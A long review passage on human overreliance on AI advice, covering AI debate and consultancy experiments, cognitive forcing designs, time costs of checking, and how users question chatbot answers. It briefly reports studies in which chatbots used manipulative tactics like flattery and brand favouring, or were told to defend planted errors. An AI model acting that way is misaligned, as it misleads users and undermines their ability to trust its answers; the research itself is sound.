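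People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgments in that analysis, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. Khan's judges, who could not see the stories they were asked about, did much better. They considered their answer at least 75% likely to be correct on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right.

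People who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain slightly more from debate, but this could be due to chance. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 without improving accuracy, while debate raised confidence from 58.2 to 67.9. Feeling more certain after talking to a single AI is therefore weak evidence of having learned the truth.

### Claims people already have opinions about

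In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Their judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. GPT-4o argued for or against each claim, citing a mixture of reliable and misleading sources that the judges couldn't open. The judges wrote a response after each of three rounds.

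Across 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. People with mainstream views and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. With consultancy, sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%, while people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, so people with broadly accurate views about a subject can still be easy to mislead about the details.

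Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Their Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.272 to 0.231. With consultancy, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so people would have done better by answering "50%" every time.

The comparison between the two methods is not entirely fair. The debates came second, and the researchers picked 51 of the 68 consultancy participants to judge them, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, though not much better informed, since their accuracy before each session was only two points higher. The seven-point improvement during the debates is more reliable than the ten-point gap between the final scores, but it still comes from a selected group.

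In the paper's consultancy sessions, people ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of cases when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.67 and a c of −0.66. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, they would have been right about 63% of the time. Their readiness to agree therefore explains about three points of the accuracy gap between consultancy and debate, and poorer discrimination explains the rest.

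*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that consultancy does worse than debate when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. With a more accurate AI, consultancy could do better than debate. If people agreed with consultants at the same rates as in Rahman's experiment, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. With a consultant that was right 95% of the time, people would be right about 82% of the time.

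In debate as tested, judges don't know which answer the AI favours, which is valuable information when the AI is usually right. Evaluative AI has the same drawback. A chatbot could give its own answer and then let a second system challenge it, but none of these experiments tried that. This design might preserve the benefit of an accurate AI, or it might bring back users' tendency to accept whatever the AI recommends.

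### How long a debate takes to read

Carro's debates contained up to 600 words and Khan's up to 900. At a typical silent reading speed of 240 words a minute, the longest would take about two and a half minutes to read in Carro's study and four in Khan's. In a pilot for Parrish's second experiment, careful judges typically spent 73 seconds on the opening arguments and quotes, then 56 seconds on the counter-arguments.

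Taking part in a debate takes longer. Rahman's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, including the judge's written responses. Judges in Khan's study spent more than 1,000 hours making 6,476 judgments across all the methods, an average of at least nine minutes each. Letting judges ask questions didn't improve accuracy in Khan's experiment, so a product could save time by showing a finished transcript.

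At two and a half minutes per debate, a ten-point gain like that in Carro's combined groups takes about 25 minutes of reading for each additional right answer. At 11 minutes per session, Rahman's seven-point gain took about two hours and 40 minutes for each one. That might be reasonable for a medical decision but not for most questions people ask a chatbot.

Users could spend that time on the evidence instead. In Si's experiment, judging a claim with Wikipedia passages took about as long as reading one of Carro's debates would. In Parrish's experiments, judges had the same time limit with or without arguments, and those who had only the story and the quotes did at least as well as those who also had arguments.

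## Making users think before they accept

Cognitive forcing makes users think before they accept an answer, whereas a debate gives them more to read. Cognitive forcing intervenes at the moment of decision, for instance by asking users for their own answer before showing the AI's, or by making them wait.

### Checklists and diagnostic time-outs

The idea comes from medicine, where Pat Croskerry described cognitive forcing strategies for doctors in 2003. A checklist makes a doctor go through each item before acting, and a diagnostic time-out makes them pause before settling on a diagnosis. Other rules require them to rule out an alternative, so a doctor who blames chest pain on indigestion might have to rule out a heart attack before sending the patient home.

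In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing doctors to think during the decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about common biases beforehand. They also cite evidence that many diagnostic errors come from biased or faulty use of information rather than a lack of knowledge. A pause can help a doctor who already knows enough to get the diagnosis right, but it won't help chatbot users with facts they don't know, such as how many hairs a gorilla has.

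### The dual-process account

Dual-process theory distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Buçinca's team used it to explain why people accept wrong AI answers and why forcing should help:

1. People make most decisions by fast thinking, because slow thinking takes effort and mental shortcuts usually work.
2. With an AI, the shortcut is to form a general view of how competent it is and accept its answers on that basis, without examining each explanation.
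3. An interruption at the moment of decision disrupts the shortcut and starts slow thinking.
4. People who think slowly about an explanation can tell whether it is sound, so they reject more of the wrong answers.

Few psychologists would dispute the first step, but Buçinca and her co-authors point out that experts rely on fast thinking to recognise familiar patterns, so making an expert deliberate could sometimes replace a good judgment with a worse one. An alternative to the second step is the cost-benefit account, in which people skip a check because it isn't worth the effort. A 30-second wait might reduce overreliance under either account, because it gives users time to think and also removes the time they would save by accepting the answer at once.

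The third step is doubtful because people can spend a pause thinking about something else. The fourth assumes that deliberate thinking leads to the right conclusion. In a 2022 blog post, computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote that the harder problems are probably those where people do reason deliberately, but from misleading beliefs or intuitions.

Hullman also questioned how much researchers learn when forcing works. If a short interruption improves people's decisions, they probably weren't paying attention before, and the result gives little guidance on how to help people who are. She added that a general lesson about stopping to think can hide differences between people, who may be thoughtless for different reasons or respond differently to an interruption.

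She still thought forcing might have a large effect compared with the alternatives. In a comment below the post, she suggested using it as a baseline to estimate how much attention alone can achieve. A designer with a new kind of explanation would then have to show that it works better than a plain interruption. The interactive maths solutions described earlier, for example, may have helped students partly by making them stop at each step.

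### The meal experiment

Buçinca's team tested cognitive forcing with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each photo of a meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. They made both choices from lists of about ten ingredients.

A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised in the photo and suggested four replacements for the one it identified as highest in carbohydrate. Its explanation gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity for each replacement. The AI chose the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something that contained little. If it missed the rice, for instance, a careful user could see rice in the photo but not in the AI's list.

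Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs:

- **Answer first:** participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind. This was meant to stop the AI's answer from anchoring their thinking.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. Participants could use the time to form their own hypothesis.
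- **AI on request:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. People sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, and the researchers hoped that those who asked would read the explanation.

Each participant used two designs and judged 12 scored meals with each, including three that the AI got wrong. The table combines the forcing designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another, and also combines the two versions that showed the explanation immediately. The percentages for meals the AI got right are estimates, calculated from the published averages for all meals and for those it got wrong.

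| Help | Found the right ingredient, AI right | Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | – |
| Immediate explanation | 72% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing users to think before accepting reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points (p = 0.003) and of correct ones by about five. The estimated d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.22 to 0.49. The criterion c moved from −0.47 to −0.19, so people also became less ready to accept any suggestion. The gain in d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.12 to 0.15, depending on how much one person's judgments resemble each other. People therefore probably got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the evidence that overreliance fell is stronger.

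Even with forcing, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Immediate explanations lowered success on those meals by 41 points compared with no AI, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. Participants also had to choose the best replacement, which was much harder. They got both parts right on 18% of these meals without AI, 3% with immediate explanations and 9% with forcing.

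Forcing didn't make people more accurate overall. They found the right ingredient in 57% of all meals with forcing and 56% with immediate explanations, while the AI alone would have been right for 75%. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. If the AI was right 95% of the time, people would find the right ingredient in 65% of meals with forcing and 69% with immediate explanations.

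The three designs may also have worked in different ways. A participant who never clicked the button to see the AI's suggestion was deciding alone, which lowers overreliance but doesn't involve checking the AI's answer.

### How people rated the designs

After each set of meals, participants rated their experience from 1 to 5.

| Statement | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
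| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusts the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

These averages only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the designs that best reduce overreliance are the ones people like least. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex than immediate explanations, but the differences in preference, trust and difficulty weren't significant.

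The conclusion rests mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse, and those who considered the task harder tended to find the right ingredient more often. But someone who trusts an AI will accept more of its errors whichever design they use, so these correlations don't establish that forcing made people dislike the system.

### People who enjoy thinking

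*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* summarises research from fields such as advertising and health communication, which found that people who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition) look for more information and process it more deeply. Buçinca's team worried that forcing would mostly help these people, who already have an advantage. The team measured the trait with four questions and divided participants at the median.

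All the figures in this table are for meals the AI got wrong.

| | High need for cognition, immediate explanation | High, forcing | Low need for cognition, immediate explanation | Low, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Found the right ingredient and the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

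Forcing significantly reduced overreliance among people high in need for cognition (p = 0.004) but not among those low in it. Success on the full task also rose significantly only in the high group. The researchers concluded that forcing could widen the gap between the groups.

That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. On the full task, forcing added nine points in the high group and three in the low group, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors. For finding the right ingredient, the gains were 21 and 17 points, both significant.

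Without forcing, people high in need for cognition accepted more of the AI's wrong ingredients than people low in it, who more often rejected the AI's ingredient and then chose another wrong one. The high group was still more accurate over all the meals. It gained the most from forcing, but it was also the only group that rated forcing significantly lower on trust and preference, so its members may be the first to turn it off.

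Later evidence on need for cognition is mixed. Cau (2025) studied loan application decisions and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people high and low in the trait.

### Hints, highlights and a disclaimer

The AI in the meal experiment was simulated and gave short suggestions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three interventions on advice from GPT-4o, which comes with a written argument. The 400 participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars from photos. They answered each question alone, then saw the advice and answered again. Half of the LSAT advice was wrong.

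One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw advice with a disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem." A third saw advice with red highlighting on words the model had generated with less certainty. The last group saw an argument that never stated its answer. For the jars, the argument left out the final calculation, so participants had to do it themselves to learn what the AI recommended.

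Hiding the answer is the clearest case of forcing, because people had to work through the advice before they could follow it. But everyone in the experiment had to answer before seeing any advice, which was one of the forcing designs in the meal experiment. Bo and colleagues therefore measured what their interventions added to answering first. They required a first answer because they thought showing advice immediately could exaggerate overreliance among paid participants, who have little stake in the task.

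On the LSAT, highlighting and hidden answers both made people significantly less likely to switch to wrong advice. People also switched to correct advice less often, but not significantly. With the disclaimer, they switched to correct advice more often and wrong advice less often, which implies they were better at telling the two apart. None of the interventions significantly changed accuracy. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% afterwards. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always kept their own answer when it was right and switched when the advice was right.

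Bo's team measured appropriate reliance by dividing the share of correct advice that people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. This ratio can improve just because people become more suspicious. If they follow 80% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, the ratio is 1.33. If they follow 40% and 20%, it rises to 2, but d′, which measures how well they tell correct advice from wrong advice, is 0.59 in both cases. The highlighting and hidden-answer groups had higher ratios than the control group, but the differences were not significant and may reflect caution more than skill.

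Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. That is surprising for one sentence repeated on every answer, and the result comes from just two LSAT questions. The team compared the ratio for each of the three interventions on the LSAT and at three cut-offs on the jar task. With twelve comparisons, one significant result could easily be luck.

No intervention improved appropriate reliance on the jar task. Hiding the AI's answer made people follow bad advice less often, but it also made them ignore good advice more often, by the broadest definition of following advice. People also took significantly longer when the answer was hidden. Someone who completes the AI's multiplication learns the number it recommended, but not whether its assumptions about the jar were right.

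### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now write a plan before they carry out a request. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans, for example by leaving out an essential step, and the errors carried over into the drafts. Participants wrote feedback on each plan and draft, and the researchers counted accepting flawed work as overreliance.

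Before giving feedback, one group chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, and the difference was significant (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The paper says the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively, but this comparison shows only that it did better than the what-if prompt.

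A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the averages. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback on average, followed by the group with both prompts, the control group and the what-if group. The adjusted analysis reversed this order, and the odds of accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high with the assumptions prompt as in the control group (p = 0.002).

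The tasks show the same reversal. People were less accurate on the flawed plans on average, but more accurate in the adjusted analysis. An analysis that accidentally predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback would explain these reversals. In that case, the assumptions prompt was significantly better than no prompt. If the analysis is right as printed, the prompt made people less accurate.

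Besides making people pause, the assumptions prompt offered possible answers that GPT-4o had written about each step, whereas the what-if prompt used a fixed template. In separate interviews with 12 people, both prompts led participants back to the source material. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. The assumptions prompt led them to notice that a step relied on information missing from the material they had been given.

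In the main experiment, ratings of overall mental effort didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people found the assumptions prompt significantly less demanding than both prompts together. Half of the people interviewed preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the what-if prompt. One person, who preferred no prompt, said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process".

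### Warnings, partial answers and questions

Unlike a pause, a warning can tell people what to be suspicious of. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. A separate tool monitored the conversation and, in two of the five groups, warned people when it detected a tactic. One of these two groups also had to write a response to the warning.

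People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without help and 53.7% with warnings alone (p = 0.004). Those who also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either figure. With 30 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that writing made the warnings less effective, but there was no sign that writing helped. The measure covered only manipulative recommendations, so the warnings may also have made people reject good ones.

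Poonsiriwong and colleagues also review three earlier experiments, including one by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. None of the three forcing designs tested reduced the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, and they failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can even make people more likely to follow automated advice.

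De Jong and colleagues (2025) tried to make people think by showing them only part of the AI's solution. Participants relied on wrong answers less with a partial explanation than with no explanation, but least with a full explanation.

Danry and colleagues (2023) turned the AI's explanations into questions. For example, a system could ask whether one case is enough to support the conclusion, instead of saying that the argument is weak because it generalises from one case. People were better at judging whether arguments were logical with these questions than with ordinary explanations or no feedback. Judging an argument's logic is a different skill from noticing that the AI's own answer is wrong, but a question might help with both if it directs attention to the weak point.

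### When thinking is enough

A simple model can help explain these mixed results. Suppose that people who don't stop to think accept a share A of all answers, right or wrong. When they do think, they accept a share R of correct answers and W of wrong ones. If they think about a share t of the answers, their acceptance rates are:

correct answers: (1 − t) × A + t × R

wrong answers: (1 − t) × A + t × W

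The gap between the two rates is therefore t × (R − W). Forcing can increase t, the share of answers people think about, but R − W depends on whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones when they think about them. If they can't, R − W is zero, and more thinking won't create a gap.

The next table uses invented numbers. People accept 90% of answers when they don't think first. After thinking, those who can check the answers accept 90% of correct ones and 30% of wrong ones, while those who can't check become more doubtful and accept 60% of both.

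| | Acceptance of correct and wrong answers, thinking about 20% | Acceptance of correct and wrong answers, thinking about 60% |
|---|---|---|
| User can check | 90% and 78% | 90% and 54% |
| User can't check | 84% and 84% | 72% and 72% |

Overreliance falls in both rows, but only the users who can check have become better at catching errors.

The meal experiment was a favourable case because the photo was on the screen and usually contained enough information to reveal the AI's mistake. The gap between acceptance of correct and wrong suggestions grew from about 8 points to 19, which in the model would mean people thought about more than twice as many suggestions. People reviewing AI plans could check them against the source material, and the assumptions prompt gave them a specific claim to look for.

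The results for decisions about psychiatric patients were much less favourable. A recommendation about someone's risk of violence is a prediction, and thinking harder may not reveal whether it is right. In the exercise experiment described earlier, people who answered first still accepted most of the AI's wrong suggestions. They may have thought carefully, but they didn't know enough about exercise to see why a tempting suggestion was wrong.

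The model also gives a possible reason why partial explanations did worse than full ones. Hiding part of a solution may make people think about more answers, which increases t, but it also removes evidence they could have used to check those answers, which reduces R − W.

This account has the same weakness as the cost-benefit account of the maze studies, since it is easy to decide after a failure that people had no way to check. It also doesn't fit the LSAT result, where the questions contained everything people needed to check the advice, yet hiding the answer didn't significantly improve appropriate reliance. Perhaps the questions were too hard for most participants, since participants got only 36.0% right on their own.

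None of these experiments varied both how much people had to think and whether they could check the answers. Researchers could test this account directly by making some people wait 30 seconds before accepting answers like the one about gorilla hair, letting others accept them immediately, and showing half of each group a reliable source on the screen. If the account is right, waiting would raise d′ only for the people who had the source.

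## What the extra effort costs in everyday use

Most of the experiments described so far used an AI that was wrong between a fifth and half of the time, and many paid people for correct decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot a question at work usually encounters fewer errors, earns nothing for catching one, and may be in a hurry.

Experiments can also leave out the people who take the least care. In one experiment from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 75 of 403 recruits failed the practice questions and did not continue. The researchers removed another 12 who had answered several questions in under three seconds or seemed distracted. These exclusions make the data cleaner but the sample less like chatbot users, many of whom skim.

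### Minutes per error caught

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a new design adds 30 seconds to each answer. It cuts the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50% to 40%, so users catch five more errors. The extra time adds up to 8.3 hours, or 100 minutes per error. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works for any design:

time per error caught = extra time per answer ÷ (share of answers that are wrong × drop in acceptance of wrong answers)

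If half of the answers were wrong, as in many experiments, users would spend 10 minutes for each error they caught. In everyday use, where errors are rarer, they would spend ten times as long per error caught, even if they behaved in the same way.

A cheaper option is to slow users down only when an answer is doubtful.

| Answers that get the extra step | Errors among them | Extra time | Errors caught | Time per error caught |
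|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 8.3 hours | 5 | 100 minutes |
| The 200 most doubtful, holding 60% of the errors | 30 | 1.7 hours | 3 | 33 minutes |
| The 200 with the lowest confidence, using a realistic score | about 24 | 1.7 hours | 2.4 | 41 minutes |
| 200 chosen at random | 10 | 1.7 hours | 1 | 100 minutes |

The saving depends mainly on how well the system identifies doubtful answers. The third row uses Shi and colleagues' result for Claude Sonnet, whose confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time. That figure would have to be about 80% for the 200 most doubtful answers to include 60% of the errors.

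The example also assumes that the extra step works as well on doubtful answers as on others, but doubtful answers may be harder to check. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who rejected a wrong suggestion on a low-confidence question found the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

Users must also keep accepting correct answers. If the design covers all 1,000 answers and lowers acceptance of correct ones by just over half a percentage point, it causes as many mistakes as it prevents. If it covers only the 200 doubtful answers, the break-even drop is about 1.8 points.

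Finally, the benefit depends on users treating the other 800 answers as they did before. Those answers still contain 20 errors. If users took the lack of a warning as a sign that an answer was correct and accepted 65% of these errors instead of 50%, they would accept three more, which would cancel the whole benefit.

### Working against the clock

Swaroop's team measured both time and overreliance. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20%. Some people saw its recommendation and a short explanation immediately, while others had to give their own answer first.

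In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. About half saw a 60-second timer for each puzzle but could take longer. In the table, overreliance means accepting either an inferior or a wrong recommendation, and an inferior medicine scores half a point.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, immediate recommendation | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| No timer, answer first | 79 | 36% | 79% |
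| Timer, immediate recommendation | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| Timer, answer first | 55 | 44% | 76% |

The timer significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the recommendation immediately. Without the timer, people who answered before seeing the recommendation took about as long as those who saw it immediately, and overreliance didn't differ significantly between the two groups. With the timer, answering first took 14 seconds longer and reduced overreliance by 15 points.

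By the formula above, that is about four minutes for each bad recommendation rejected. If only 5% of the recommendations had been bad, it would have been 31 minutes. These figures may overstate the design's benefit, because the scores didn't differ significantly. Some people may have replaced one bad answer with another or rejected good advice. The paper doesn't report how often people accepted the best recommendations, so we can't calculate d′.

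Hurrying may also become a habit. In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Those who started without the timer sped up when it appeared and stayed fast after it was removed. People who learn to use an AI under deadlines might therefore check its answers less even when they have time, although a 20-minute session can't show how long the habit lasts.

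### What users do in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what users wrote after 489,283 chatbot answers. The conversations came from a collection of publicly shared chats and a collection of ChatGPT chats that users had agreed to release. In 368,644 cases, the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. Users visibly questioned 28.7% of these answers by asking for support or disputing them.

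That is more questioning than the experiments might suggest, but it isn't the share of answers that people verify, because the records don't show web searches or clicks on links and the analysis leaves out answers that got no reply. We also don't know which answers were wrong. An AI model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" and "challenging" labels but only 81% of its "accepting" labels.

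Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Users questioned more than 70% of the answers in a tenth of the conversations with at least five relevant exchanges. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than help with writing (5.2%).

The wording of an answer had a weaker connection with what users did next. After the chatbot refused part of a request, the odds that a user would dispute the answer instead of accepting it were about twice as high. They were 1.67 times as high after a disclaimer and 1.24 times as high when the chatbot suggested checking. After an expression of uncertainty, the odds of a request for support were only 10% higher, and the odds of a dispute only 4% higher. These associations don't show that the wording caused users' reactions, since chatbots may add disclaimers to the questions that people are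 most likely to argue about.

Users also had few sources to check. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The saved conversations may have lost some links that were on the screen, so the real gap is probably smaller.

Anthropic surveyed 129 participants in its Claude Academy for *How people check Claude's work*. Participants usually described checking the work by comparing it with something outside the chat. The biggest barrier was a lack of expertise in the subject. People often developed new checking habits after catching an error too late. People who take a course on using AI are probably more careful than most.

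Polished work may get less scrutiny. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* found that when Claude produced something like a document or a piece of code, users gave more detailed instructions than in ordinary conversations, but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Some of them may have tested the code or read the document outside the conversation, where the index wouldn't have recorded it.

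### Habits of people who miss errors

Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people working with a GPT-4 chatbot (*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, 2026). The researchers had planted plausible errors in its answers and told the chatbot to defend them. Participants ranked survival items, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task.

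The team cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar ones and looked for groups with unusually high or low overreliance. Five differences emerged:

- **Copying:** people who kept more of the errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. The others did so one to three times and edited what they had pasted.
- **Reading the task:** people who kept fewer errors often began by reading the task closely.
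- **Going back to the chatbot:** in the ranking task, some people returned to its answer for each item. Those who relied on it less read the answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
- **Editing:** people who kept more errors scrolled quickly to an obvious place and pasted a large block of text, while the others changed particular words and phrases.
- **Hesitating:** some people paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer anyway.

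The last pattern makes it less reassuring that users question 28.7% of answers. One participant told the chatbot why they disagreed and reported that "it convinced me". Asking a chatbot whether it is sure gives the user no independent evidence. However, only nine people showed this pattern, and the chatbot's instructions made it less likely to change its answer than a real one might be.

Some of the other patterns are close to the outcome they are supposed to predict. Someone who pastes a whole summary also pastes its errors, so it isn't surprising that heavy copying went with more errors. Liu's team acknowledge that the 15-minute limit may have caused some of the copying. They don't yet have enough data to build a reliable detector.

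Companies and public bodies also offer chatbots to customers, patients and employees. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the evidence relevant to these systems and found few studies of them in real settings. They distinguish between suspecting an answer, checking it and acting on it (reliance), which researchers often merge. Of the 18 studies in their table, only two examined suspicion and six checking, while nearly all measured reliance.

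General warnings that the AI can make mistakes are easy to add, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In one trial, such a warning didn't change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail was more promising and improved error detection in a study of three kinds of task.

### Adapting help to the person and the moment

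If most users skip most checks, a system could interrupt them only when doing so helps. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to learn from data when to give which kind of help. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For each question, the system could offer no help, an explanation alone, an explanation with a recommendation, or both on request.

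The researchers first varied the help at random for 142 people, who answered 24 questions each with the system available. They sorted these decisions into 64 situations, based on the topic, the person's knowledge, their need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking) and whether the AI was right. They then scored each kind of help with this formula:

reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without AI

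With λ set to 0, the system chose the help with which people in that situation had most often been right. With λ set to 1, it chose the help that best prepared them to answer alone. Each combination of situation and help had only about 13 decisions on average.

The version built for accuracy did better than always showing a recommendation and explanation in two tests, the first with 316 new people and the second with 964. In the first test, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time with this version and 59% of the time on their own. The AI alone was right 71% of the time. The version built for learning helped people low in need for cognition in the first test but showed no clear benefit in the second.

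The gain in accuracy came from a system that had information on whether the AI was right, a serious limitation that the researchers acknowledge. The system often withheld help when the AI was wrong. With only two options, a system with that information could always recommend the correct one. The experiment therefore shows how much adaptive help might achieve with perfect information, but a real system would have to rely on an imperfect confidence score.

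Swaroop's team studied adapting AI assistance to each person. How often someone accepted bad recommendations in the first half of a session predicted whether they would in the second. In an exploratory analysis of people working with a timer, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% among those who relied on the AI most. It mainly slowed the others down. This suggests asking only people who rely heavily on the AI to answer first, and only on hard questions, but the analysis included about two dozen such people and needs repeating.

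In the same experiment, when there was no timer, people who saw an immediate recommendation on only some of the puzzles accepted more of the bad recommendations than people who saw one on every puzzle. Selective designs, which interrupt users on only some answers, might therefore make them less careful with the rest, such as the 800 unflagged answers in the example.

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a side effect in the other direction in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*. They gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects, with a button that revealed an AI's answer. In one group, anyone who had outscored the AI on a subject in a short quiz had to click a second button, which reminded them that they had scored higher and asked whether they really wanted to see the AI's answer.

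People in this group looked at the AI's answers less often, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. They looked less often even in biology, where the AI had the most to offer. Nobody had outscored the AI in that subject, so nobody saw the second button there. They may have concluded that the AI was weak in general or become more confident in themselves.

The quiz had only five questions per subject, so it was a rough guide to who needed help. Someone who can answer 60% of such questions would get at least four out of five right about a third of the time. The researchers also recorded only final answers, so we can't tell from fewer clicks whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice.

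Liu and colleagues suggest using people's behaviour to decide when to interrupt them, instead of asking how much they trust the AI, as *Adjust for Trust* did. A system might highlight names and numbers when someone pastes a long passage, or suggest an outside source when they keep asking the same question. Nobody appears to have tested whether these triggers help people catch errors.

### Habituation and dropout

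Even a well-timed interruption may stop working once people are used to it. In the invented example, a design that covers every answer catches one extra error per 200 answers. For someone who asks ten questions a day, the extra step would take five minutes a day and help about once every 20 days. They might reasonably decide it was a waste of time.

*When not to help* (2025) describes a driver who has parked in their own garage countless times and still gets collision warnings. People who see many unnecessary alerts can become less sensitive to the important ones. The paper proposes predicting whether a person would decide correctly with and without help, so that a system can account for the risk of driving them away by helping too often.

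If habituation halved the benefit of the invented design but the step still took 30 seconds, users would spend 200 minutes for each error caught. In practice, people would probably learn to click through faster, which would reduce both the time spent and the benefit.

Experiments that last less than an hour can't measure how the extra effort affects people in everyday use. *Safety Nudges* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use by testing a browser extension that warns people about risks while they use ChatGPT or Claude. But every participant went first without visible warnings and then with them, so any change could have come from different tasks or from knowing that researchers were studying chatbot risks. The researchers note that people pay less attention to security warnings they see repeatedly, and call for longer trials to find out whether this also happens with the extension's warnings.

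There is even less evidence about dropout. Paid participants can't switch off the design they are testing or move to another chatbot, as ordinary users can. People rated forcing designs as more complex than immediate explanations, which is a reason to expect some users to leave, but the ratings don't measure how many would. A trial would need to record who disables the feature and whether those users had been accepting the most errors.

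### Who does the extra work

Making a feature optional keeps it from annoying users but changes who benefits. When Buçinca's team offered AI help on request, people with a high need for cognition opened it 52% of the time, compared with 21% for people with a low need for cognition. An optional checking tool might likewise attract mainly people who would have checked anyway.

Blanchard and colleagues raise a similar concern about knowledge of AI. They cite research in which people who understood AI less were more open to using it, partly because it seemed magical to them. These people may also be the least likely to question its answers, though the review found no study that tested both together.

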